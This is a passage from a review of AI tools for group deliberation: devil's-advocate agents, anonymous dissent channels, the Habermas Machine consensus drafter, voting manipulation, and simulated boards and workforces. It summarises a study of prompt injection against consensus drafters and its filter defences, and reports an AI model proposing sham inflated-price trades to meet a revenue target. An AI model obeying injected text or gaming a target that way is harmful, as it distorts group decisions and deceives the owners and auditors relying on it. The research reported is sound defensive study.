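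If the difference is real, it could be because people can drop a machine's prediction without embarrassment, while dropping the majority's view means taking back something they have just said. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the LLM's arguments were too weak to move a majority, or that attacking the majority made people less confident and less willing to talk. A newer model might argue better, but its attacks on the majority could still put people off.

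Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lower than members of any other groups did. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a devil's advocate did (3.8 versus 4.4 out of 5).

### Two designs for protecting a junior member

The participants in Chiang and colleagues' study were strangers of equal rank, so nobody took a risk by disagreeing. Lee and colleagues built two systems for groups in which disagreeing is risky for some members.

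In the simpler design, the AI writes its own objections. About every eight messages, GPT-4o summarises any position that at least two of the four members share. It then follows separate instructions to write a message that agrees with that position before gently questioning it. Another program compares the draft with earlier messages to avoid repetition. If the head and the senior colleague had both praised A, the AI might write that A's experience is impressive and ask whether anyone has looked into how A manages people.

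The other design also lets the junior member message the AI privately, an idea that *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described earlier. The system stores the message until the AI's next turn, then rewords it as the AI's own opinion and posts it. If no message is waiting, the AI writes its own objection.

If the AI posted only when somebody had written to it, every post would reveal that a member of the group disagreed. Because the AI also posts these extra objections, the seniors should be unable to tell whether a person is behind any given objection.

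### What happened to the juniors

Lee and colleagues tested the designs on 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. The chat labelled every message with the writer's rank, and the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. An earlier report, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, gives the sums: 20,000 won for each senior, and 15,000 for the junior plus a possible 5,000. (Everyone received 20,000 in the end.)

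Each group had 20 minutes to choose an employee to promote and another 20 to choose a contractor. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability, and juniors had instructions to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually began in a minority of one. Every group did one task without AI. For the other, 12 groups had only the AI's own objections, and another 12 also had the private channel, which only the junior knew about.

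The table shows the juniors' averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The brackets give the estimated change compared with having no AI. These estimates differ from the gaps between the averages because the statistical model allows for differences between individuals and gives extreme answers less weight.

| Juniors' answers and behaviour | No AI | AI's own objections | With private channel |
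|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions (psychological safety) | 4.25 | 4.08 (−0.01, not significant) | 3.17 (−1.40, p < 0.001) |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 (−0.53, p < 0.05) | 4.42 (+0.96, p < 0.001) |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 (+0.89, p < 0.01) | 2.92 (−1.08, p < 0.001) |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 (+1.17, p < 0.001) | 3.25 (−0.63, p < 0.05) |
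| Felt they had influence | 3.54 | 4.08 (+0.43, not significant) | 2.42 (−1.24, p < 0.001) |
| Mental strain | 4.42 | 4.67 (−0.24, not significant) | 4.67 (+0.81, p < 0.05) |
| Time pressure | 3.92 | 4.50 (+0.40, not significant) | 4.92 (+1.08, p < 0.05) |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 (−0.05, not significant) | 15.2 (+0.05, not significant) |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 (−28, not significant) | 709 (+130, p < 0.05) |

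When the AI raised its own objections, juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalised, but no more comfortable speaking. The private channel, which was meant to protect them, made them feel worse on nearly every measure and hardly changed the seniors' ratings.

Neither design changed the groups' decisions much. Across the experiment, groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. Neither task had a right answer, so we can't tell whether the groups should have listened to their juniors more. One junior quoted in Lee and colleagues' 2025 report said that deciding without the AI would take less energy if the outcome was going to be the same anyway.

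The 2025 report almost certainly covers the same people as 12 of the groups in the larger study, because the results match, so it does not separately confirm the benefits of AI objections. In the task without AI, the juniors whose other task had only the AI's own objections rated their comfort at 3.67 on average, so those whose other task had the private channel must have averaged about 4.83. The latter group averaged 3.17 with the channel, a larger difference than the table suggests. The difference between 3.67 and 4.83 also shows how much two sets of 12 juniors can vary by chance, and the study measured psychological safety by agreement with a single statement. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because each junior served as their own comparison, but its size is very uncertain.

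### Why the private channel backfired

Lee and colleagues conclude that the private channel increased juniors' participation but made them feel less safe. In the interviews, one senior thought the junior had become a little more willing to give an opinion because the AI seemed to be on the junior's side.

However, the evidence for more participation is weak. Juniors with the private channel sent no more messages than juniors without AI. They did type more, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Seniors in the same groups, who had no private channel, also typed more, averaging 611 characters against 537 without AI, so some of these groups may simply have been more talkative.

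The interviews are more helpful on why juniors felt worse. One junior had expected the group to take an opinion more seriously when it came from the AI, and felt "a little intimidated" when that didn't happen. Seniors described ignoring the AI because it was an AI. A junior loses nothing if the group ignores an objection that the AI made up, and may even be glad not to be the only dissenter. But if the AI has reworded the junior's own argument, the junior has to watch the group reject it without anyone else knowing whose it was. Defending the argument in the open chat would also risk revealing who wrote it.

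The channel was also awkward to use. Juniors had to read the materials, follow the discussion and decide what to tell the AI, then wait up to eight messages for it to speak, and by then the group might have moved on. One complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender preview and edit the wording and choose when to post it. That would make the channel less awkward, but the group could still ignore the message.

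Another, simpler explanation may be that offering people a secret way to disagree implies that disagreeing openly is dangerous. A junior who had not worried much about the seniors might start to worry when given a secret channel. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of being ignored, but a company could test it by giving some juniors a channel and seeing how those who never use it feel.

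### Objections that people learn to ignore

In both of Lee and colleagues' designs, seniors could dismiss an objection because it came from a machine. In the 2025 report, one senior said the AI had been a useful trigger at first, but that they increasingly tended to ignore it. Several participants thought they would have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. Presenting the AI as a person would be deceptive, and people would probably trust every later message less once they found out.

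Lee and colleagues propose making the group respond to an objection before it can close the discussion, for instance with a short reply from each member or a quick re-rating of the options. They have not tested this. It would at least stop the head of department from silently ignoring an objection, but it would waste everyone's time whenever the objection was bad.

An AI that has to object on a schedule will make many bad objections. The groups in Lee and colleagues' experiment exchanged about 60 messages per task, so an AI that spoke after every eight would have objected about seven times in 20 minutes, whether or not there was anything to object to. Since it always questioned the majority's current view, it also changed sides when the group did. Seniors noticed this and found the AI less credible for it. A sincere dissenter keeps making the same case, and that persistence is part of why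 people reconsider.

Chiang and colleagues saw similar reactions. When their devil's advocate repeated itself, one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". It also kept asking groups to consider information that nobody had given them. In another group, it urged people to look beyond the criminal history of a defendant with 19 prior crimes, and a participant objected that there was no need to rethink. The participant may have been wrong about the defendant, but when an AI questions every conclusion, people can't tell which objections deserve their time.

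A group would find it easier to take an AI seriously if it objected less often. Lee and colleagues suggest saving objections for certain moments, such as when a group converges quickly or when members repeat their agreement without new evidence. The private channel makes this difficult, because the fewer objections the AI invents, the more likely it is that any given one came from the junior. To protect a junior with one serious point, the AI has to hide it among six others that the group has good reason to skip.

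### Guessing who wrote it

Even if the AI rewords a message to hide the writer's style, the content can reveal who sent it. The facts that a group most needs from a quiet member are often the ones that identify that member. In the original hiring case, only the analyst has heard that half of A's last team left within a year. If the AI suddenly posts that fact, the head will wonder where it came from and, with only two colleagues in the group, will soon work it out.

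Lee and colleagues' experiment avoided most of this problem. The juniors and seniors disagreed about how much risk to take, and an AI could easily have raised the same points unprompted. The seniors also did not know that the private channel existed, so they had no reason to look for an author. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in practice everyone would normally know what such a system can do. Only the junior in each group could use the channel, so a senior who knew about it and suspected that a person was behind a message could only have suspected the junior.

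Letting everyone use the channel would increase the number of possible authors, but only by two or three in a small committee. The AI could also turn the fact into a question that anybody might ask, such as whether someone has checked how long people stay on A's teams. The group could then find out from A's references. This hides the analyst better than rewording the claim, but it depends on somebody checking. Lee and colleagues don't report whether any seniors guessed that a message came from the junior, so we don't know how well even their version hid the author.

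### Who can read the private messages

Even when the analyst's name is hidden from the committee, the company can still find it. Lee and colleagues' system stores each private message in a database and marks it as used once the AI has reworded it. It is easier to trust a research team with such a record than to trust an employer with it. In a workplace version, an administrator or a manager with the authority to request the original message could match it to its sender. The logs that Claude Tag keeps for administrators raise the same problem.

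The company could delete each message as soon as the AI has posted it, or not record who sent it. Either would make abuse harder to investigate, and Lee and colleagues warn that people may use anonymity to post harmful or irresponsible things. Before sending a message, the analyst should at least know who can read it, because a promise that "the group won't see your name" may be true but still mislead someone who mainly worries about their manager.

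Senior people could also use the channel to their own advantage. Lee and colleagues point out that a majority might exploit anonymity to strengthen its position. If everyone on the hiring committee can write to the AI privately, the head of department can send it an argument for A, which would then appear to be the AI's own neutral view. The analyst, already outnumbered, would then seem to be disagreeing with the AI as well.

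## Drafting a statement the group can accept

A drafter such as the Habermas Machine collects private messages from everybody and turns them into one text, whereas an AI that passes on one member's private message gives that member an extra voice. Google DeepMind named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, October 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK. They collected the data in 2023, so the language model behind the results is several generations old. Much of the research since then has been on what people's approval of a statement proves and how easily somebody could manipulate the text.

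### From private opinions to one text

Professional mediators sometimes meet each side separately and then propose terms that both might accept. The Habermas Machine follows this pattern, so the members never talk to each other. In the experiments, a group of about five people spent some 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each member privately writes what they think and why, in 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
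3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs steps 2 to 4 several times, which gives the group several statements to look at.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and the members rank those too.
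7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The second model was trained on rankings by earlier participants. It gives each statement a score, r, that predicts how much a particular member will agree with it. The predicted chance that the member prefers statement 1 to statement 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

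This prediction step seems to matter more than the quality of the writing. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues credit the simulated election with most of the statements' approval. The small, specially trained predictor also did better than a much larger general-purpose model. A manager who pastes everyone's opinions into a chatbot and asks for a compromise is therefore using a very different system from the one in the experiments.

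Predicting what people want is difficult, though. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals and had them predict choices they had not seen. The models generally did better than a rule that assumes everyone always sides with the candidate closest to their own politics, but that rule is a weak baseline. Writing more drafts may not help either, since extra drafts are useful only if the predictor can tell which ones people will like. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the Habermas Machine built on a small open model, with AI models standing in for the members. Its results were not clearly better with 50 drafts than with one.

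### How the voting rule picks a winner

Suppose a department of seven people wants a joint statement on office attendance, and the system has written three drafts. Draft A requires everyone to come in on the same three days. Draft B lets each team's manager set the days. Draft C has no required days.

Three members rank the drafts A, B, C, because they mainly want colleagues in the same building. Two rank them B, C, A, because they dislike company-wide rules. The last two rank them C, A, B, because they want no rule at all but prefer a common rule to one their own manager makes up.

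In pairwise comparisons, draft A beats draft B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. So whichever draft the group adopts, a majority would have preferred another one.

The Habermas Machine settles such cases with the Schulze method, which compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. A beats B with 5 votes and B beats C with 5, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 5. The only chain from C back to A is C's direct win, with 4 votes, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because its direct win has 5 votes, while the chain from B back to A runs through C and includes the 4-vote win. The method therefore selects A, in effect overriding the closest result and choosing the draft that the smallest majority would want to replace.

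Another advantage of the Schulze method for an AI drafter is that near-copies don't split the vote. Sixteen drafts from one model are likely to include some. If only first choices counted, A would lead with three votes to two each for B and C. But if the model had written two versions of A, its three supporters might split between them, and A would lose its lead.

### What changed in the experiments

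The comparison with human mediators used 75 groups of six. One person in each group, chosen at random, wrote statements for the other five. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for winning statements, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words against the human mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

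The AI did modestly better than amateurs, in a test that left out the round of criticism. Its speed was a more obvious advantage, since it took seconds and the people took several minutes.

Criticism improved the AI's statements. In the three main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they simply liked the later text because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everybody wrote criticisms but the system ignored some of them. People preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

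The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group of five split four to one scored 60 and a unanimous group scored 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person doing so in every five discussions. In the first of the main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

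In a separate set of 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without getting a group statement, and their division did not change. So the statement seems to have an effect that reading other views does not. But these people didn't talk to each other either, and the experiments don't show that the Habermas Machine reduces division more than an ordinary argument would. An exploratory analysis found similar movement in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

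The results for minorities are mixed. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement. For example, if the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's are at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave minorities a weight of 0.29, equal to their average share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36.

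The statements tended to give dissenters more space, but the members' own opinions tended to move slightly towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

Researchers have since proposed other uses for AI drafters. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) simulated coalitions forming around AI-written compromises, and its AI mediators reduced the number of rounds needed to reach a compromise. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that human attention now limits how many people can take part. That would remove the members' own reading and criticism, the part of the procedure that improved the statements.

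### Lying to the voting rule, and to the drafter

In the example with seven members, draft A won, but it was the last choice of the two members who honestly rank the drafts B, C, A. They could get a draft they prefer by reporting C, B, A instead.

| Contest | Honest rankings | After two members switch B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 5 to 2 | A wins 5 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins 5 to 2 | C wins 4 to 3 |
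| C against A | C wins 4 to 3 | C wins 4 to 3 |
| Final winner | A | C |

C now beats both of the others, and the two members prefer it to A. The three who favour A can't change this result, because four of the seven rankings put C first. But both members have to lie, because one lying alone would only produce a tie between A and C. They also need a good idea of how the others will vote.

Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that when three or more options can win, any non-random rule that picks one winner from people's rankings will sometimes let a voter gain by ranking dishonestly, unless one person dictates the outcome. AI representatives could look for these opportunities too. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test that checks every ballot an AI voter could cast and records which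 ones would benefit that voter.

Members of a Habermas Machine group can misreport their preferences directly when they rank the statements themselves. In the simulated election, the model fills in their ballots, so they can misreport only through how they word their opinions and criticisms. One of the two members might write "I couldn't work with fixed office days, and having no required days matters most to me", and not mention that they would actually prefer each team to choose. If the predicted ranking reflects what they wrote, it will place C above B for them.

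Rankings limit the effect of such exaggeration on the election. However angrily someone writes about A, the predictor can rank it no lower than last. But the same words are also given to the model that writes the drafts, and no similar limit applies to their effect on the text. The round of criticism may increase the temptation to exaggerate. If revised statements tend to move towards the dissenters, a member might gain by sounding more unhappy than they are.

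Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that the system assumes people give their sincere views. They expect manipulation to be hard to predict in such a complex system, but warn that people might learn to do it with repeated use. This is more likely in a workplace, where the same people may use it every month, than among strangers who take part once.

The closest test so far studied a cruder kind of manipulation. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, took real opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments and replaced one in each group with text meant to override the drafter's task. They checked whether the group statement still took the same side. All three models they tested were vulnerable, especially when the group was evenly divided. These were small general-purpose models,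 so the test can't show whether the Habermas Machine's election would have rejected the distorted drafts.

Defences helped only partly. Gudiño and colleagues filtered out suspicious texts, reduced the remaining opinions to a position and a list of reasons, and gave the drafter extra training. With these defences, the attacks almost never reversed a clear group view. But the system still often turned an even split into a clear yes or no, which is a serious weakness because an evenly split committee is the one most likely to want a mediator. In some groups that leaned moderately against a proposal, the system also changed its reading of the group's view more than half the time, even when nobody had attacked it.

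This kind of filter also can't catch ordinary exaggeration. The one tested flagged 99.3% of the planted texts and none of the real opinions, but a colleague who overstates a real preference writes something that looks like any other opinion. Researchers could study this by paying some participants according to how close the final statement comes to a position they have privately chosen, and comparing their groups with groups that have no such incentive. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* leaves strategic misreporting to future work.

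### A text everyone accepts can be vague or wrong

A drafter that aims for approval has a reason to leave out whatever people disagree about. In the attendance case, "We value both flexibility and time together" might get seven votes without settling whether anyone has to come in on Tuesday. Tessler and colleagues accept that seeking approval might produce short, bland statements in large groups. They say the statements were informative in small groups, and the outside raters' judgements support this. For a thousand people, they suggest finding common ground at 100 tables of ten and then combining the tables' statements in stages, so that people can check each stage.

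They also argue that common ground need not mean that everyone holds the same view. A statement can say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which gives the next meeting an agenda. This is a good answer if the drafter is told to write such statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different instruction could make the same system highlight disagreement. But the system selects for approval, and an honest account of a disagreement might get less approval than a pleasant sentence that hides it.

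A group can also agree on a statement that is wrong. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If all seven members wrongly believe that the lease requires the office to be open five days a week, a good drafter will include that mistake in the statement and word it more clearly than they could.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, using AI agents that started from the same answers. In the two most careful comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. Their consensus was not related to whether they had the right answer. Because the agents were debating among themselves, the experiment provides little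 direct evidence about people who use an AI drafter. It does show why a company that rehearses a decision with AI agents should not treat their agreement as a sign that the decision is sound.

Tessler and colleagues reply that drafting should be one stage in a longer process. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, and an AI could provide information in a similar way. That seems right, but they left out the expert stage when they ran their test with a representative sample of 200 people, so they have not shown how well the two stages work together.

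### Members don't argue, and the drafter sets the terms

Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the procedure leaves out deliberation. Participants work alone, writing two texts and judging two sets of statements. They never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees, and they don't see how others answer their reasons. On this account, the system takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, whereas discussion is supposed to help people work out what they should want.

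Tessler and colleagues answer that privacy protects people from social pressure and may make them more honest. In surveys, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view. The researchers concede that written mediation may not build the trust and empathy that talking face to face can. They say it is still an open question whether a group needs that trust to carry out what it agreed.

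Better measurement could settle part of this dispute. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined", because high rankings can't show whether people worked through their differences or the AI found wording that nobody minded. Flechtner proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, members rate a list of considerations and rank the possible policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so an average gap of 0.1 gives 0.8 and an average gap of 0.5 gives 0.

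A high score means that people who see the issue alike also want similar things, and that people who want different things can trace this to seeing the issue differently. Two members can therefore score well while still disagreeing about office days. The index would show whether a drafter had helped them understand why they disagree. Flechtner's data come from 1,980 discussions among AI agents, so they don't show that people using the Habermas Machine failed to reason together. His proposal is still useful, and he argues that the same gap in evaluation affects organisations' strategic decisions when values conflict.

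The objection is also about who frames the question. In the experiments, an AI generated questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed those likely to cause offence. As Palomo Hernández acknowledges, a group could bring its own question. The AI's framing is harder to avoid in the drafts, because members can only rank what it has written. If all 16 drafts focus on how many days people should spend in the office, nobody can vote for one that starts from which tasks need people in the same room. Members can raise this in their criticism, but by then the first draft has already shaped the discussion, much as a facilitator's running summary can.

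Tessler and colleagues looked for bias and found that groups that received more statements favouring the majority did not move significantly further towards it. This is reassuring about which side the texts favoured, but they didn't test whether the texts left out other ways of seeing the issue. In the later paper, they say that the system had no special mechanism for making the candidate statements diverse, and suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that members can correct them. A group could also let members add their own drafts to the list, which would give a neglected framing a chance of winning.

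### Using a drafter at work

Participants in the 2024 experiments were UK residents discussing public policy online, and none of the seven evaluation experiments took place in a workplace. Tessler and colleagues suggest university governance, school boards, neighbourhood associations and non-profit organisations as some of the most practical places to use such a system, and these bodies often vote. The results are harder to apply to a department in a firm, which usually has a head who can overrule everyone else.

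The voting rule gives the head one vote in seven. If the head will make the final decision anyway, the members should know before they write, because their statement is then advice and they may word it to suit the head. A head who would never accept draft C should rule it out at the start. Otherwise the group could work to agree on a text that the head then rejects, and members would have less reason to be honest next time.

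In the experiments, a private criticism came from a stranger, but in a team of seven, colleagues can often guess who objected to fixed days. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that approval is not enough, and that people must be able to trace and contest how a system has used their contributions. That would help a member whose point has disappeared from the draft, but in a small team, a trace that everyone can read would also expose the dissenter. A reasonable compromise would be to show each member only how the system used their own words.

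Familiarity also makes manipulation easier. The two members who gained by lying about B and C needed to know roughly what the other five wanted, and people who have worked together for years often do. But colleagues may notice if someone who has always wanted teams to choose suddenly demands no rules at all, and that could damage the person's reputation.

Finally, a firm has to act on the text, whereas the statements in the experiments only expressed a group's opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A workplace statement needs to say who will do what and by when, but drafting for broad approval tends to leave these details vague. A simple check is to ask each member, before the group adopts the text, to write down separately which days they would come in next week if it were in force. If the answers conflict, the members still disagree about what to do, even if they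 all approve of the wording.

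## Simulating options before the group chooses

A group can unanimously accept a statement that commits it to a bad plan, so it may want to predict an option's consequences before adopting it. People use "simulation" for three different ways of doing this with AI. Suppose a company with 400 staff is deciding whether to leave its city-centre office for a cheaper site an hour away. It could have an AI search a mathematical model of rent, hiring costs and sales for the most profitable way to move. It could have an LLM answer as each of the 400 employees. Or it could have several LLMs act out the board meeting that will decide.

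| | AI searching a mathematical model | Simulated stakeholders | Simulated meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Equations for costs, hiring and sales, with the company's own figures | A profile of each person and a question about the move | The board papers, an agenda and a role for each LLM |
| What the system does | The AI tries a plan, the equations work out the result, and the AI adjusts the plan and tries again | The LLM answers once for each profile, and software adds up the answers | The LLMs take turns to speak, each reading what the others wrote, and then vote |
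| What comes out | Predicted profit under each plan | Predicted share of staff who would accept the move, object or resign | A transcript and a decision |
| What would show it to be wrong | The equations can't reproduce the company's past results | Real employees answer differently | On past cases, its decisions turn out no better than a simple rule |

The finance director can read the equations and change one that looks wrong. An LLM's assumptions about employees or directors come from its training, and nobody at the company can read and change them in the same way, so the main way to check them is to compare them with real people and real outcomes.

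### Playing a model of the market

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an early test of an LLM in a simulated market. Between February and July 2024, 344 people ran a car company in a game based on real prices and sales, and GPT-4o played the same game. GPT-4o beat the human players on most measures, including profit and market share, but it coped badly with sudden disruptions, and the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner than the best human players. The result is still widely quoted, but it is mostly of historical interest because GPT-4o is now several generations old.

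In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play a business-school exercise in which a battery maker divides its research budget between an established technology and a new one over eight simulated years. Some models from around early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students, but the newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 fell below it. The newer models tended to protect the existing business and neglect the new technology. However, the score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final sales of the new technology, and GPT-5 did well on profit, so a company that cared mainly about profit would have ranked the models differently.

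Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put 11 models in charge of a lender's finances in an 11-year simulation. Only 16% of the models' runs reached the end without running out of cash, while two finance professionals survived every time. Most failures came during simulated economic downturns, a weakness similar to GPT-4o's. The professionals had built up cash before the downturns, but GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of months.

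*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models $1 million to run a simulated software company for 500 days. In the best of three runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 finished with less than they started with. A fixed set of rules without an LLM finished with $15.8 million, although the researchers had picked the best of several versions.

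The strongest recent models can beat simple rules in at least one simulated business. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had each of eight models run a coffee roaster that traded with five other AI-run firms for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, compared with $3,163 for a rule-based roaster, but three of the eight models did worse than the rules. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best model fell well behind strategies designed by people in a simulated cross-border shop. A company therefore can't assume that a new AI has found a good plan, and should at least run a simple rule through the same simulation and compare the results.

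An AI that tries thousands of simulated plans will tend to pick one that the model's equations overrate, and a more capable AI doesn't make those equations more accurate. If the company's model treats all employees as equally easy to replace, the AI may favour a quick move that drives out the most experienced people, because losing them barely lowers the plan's score.

In the coffee experiment, Sugiura and colleagues also gave both roasters a revenue target, and GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods to each other at inflated prices so that both could record more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. Auditors treat trades like these as a warning sign of fraud, so the company should also check how a plan reaches its target before adopting it.

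### One AI board against six human ones

In the best-known test of a simulated meeting, researchers at Wharton and INSEAD gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of LLMs. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 5 November 2025) reports the results. According to INSEAD's summary of the article, the AI directors followed standard board procedure and kept track of the discussion through a shared memory system.

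Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, a column in Director magazine, explains the scoring. Each board had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting, which produced a transcript. The human boards rated themselves, and independent human experts and AI assessors evaluated all seven boards on eight criteria:

- decision quality
- how practical the decision was to implement
- collective learning
- participation by the directors
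- use of facts
- a fair and inclusive process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. The assessors thought the human boards kept returning to the same points and made little use of the papers, whereas the AI board cited figures from them and set out next steps. They found the AI board weaker on the informal and interpersonal side of a board's work.

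Neither Stern nor INSEAD's summary mentions blind scoring, in which the assessors would not know which boards were human. Even with the names removed, the assessors might have recognised the AI boards, because all their members had absorbed every page of the board papers. The AI assessors may also have favoured the tidy way LLMs write, although the human experts made similar criticisms of the human boards' decisions.

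The comparison also included only one AI board. The six human boards give some idea of how much human boards vary, but a single AI board can't show whether another run would have reached the same decision. Researchers could easily fix this by running the AI meeting a hundred times and counting how often the decision changes.

### Why a good meeting can make a bad decision

Most of the eight criteria describe how the meeting went. The assessors judged even "decision quality" from the boards' discussions and decisions, and neither account reports a comparison with what happened to a real company.

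The papers for the office move might show a saving of £2 million a year but not mention that the dozen engineers who maintain the main product all live far from the new office. Simulated directors could quote the figures correctly, give everyone a turn to speak and approve the move with a clear timetable. They would score well on nearly every criterion. A human director who knows the engineers might keep returning to the same worry without quite explaining it, and an assessor could mark the director down for repetition.

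The hidden-profile problem applies here too, because the AI directors can pool only what somebody has written down, and they have all read the same papers. Hesitation is also sometimes the right response to weak evidence. In Shao's replays of human discussions, AI groups' agreement was unrelated to whether they had the right answer, which is another reason not to take a resolution's clarity as a sign that it is correct.

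A simulated meeting may not predict how real people would run theirs. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) compared LLM and human groups playing *Port of Mars*, a game in which players weigh their own points against the upkeep of a shared settlement. Groups with individualist outlooks ranked similarly whether LLMs or humans played, but communitarian groups earned far fewer points when LLMs played them. A company would not know in advance which kind of board its simulation could imitate.

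Yakubovich and colleagues conclude that AI boards won't replace human ones but can already help them plan by testing options and revealing blind spots. This claim is more modest than the scores might suggest, and more convincing. If a simulation raises the question of where the engineers live, the company can check, however reliable the simulated directors are. The same is true of scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) asked GPT-4 for three events that could make business schools obsolete, and it gave three reasonable ones, such as employers coming to prefer practical skills. A board can use such a list to prepare without trusting the model's estimates of how likely each event is.

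### Do simulated people answer like the real ones?

The company could simulate its staff instead of its board. The most thorough test of this approach used digital twins, which are LLMs that each imitate one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, preferences and background. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins and compared their answers on 164 outcomes.

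They measured closeness as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. An average gap of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the LLM knew about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
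| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No LLM, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise twins that are "75% accurate", but an LLM that knew nothing about the person did almost as well. The 500 answers helped more in telling people apart, but the correlation was still weak at 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. They tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

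An earlier study that built twins from two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that it compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing preferences that nearly everyone shares. To predict who will resign over an office move, the company needs to know how employees differ on one question, and the lower figure measures how well twins predict such differences.

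Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, got a similar result from a much larger European sample. They described each of 14,000 people in 28 countries to an LLM and compared its answers to 15 attitude questions with the person's own. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Stronger models were available by then and might do somewhat better.

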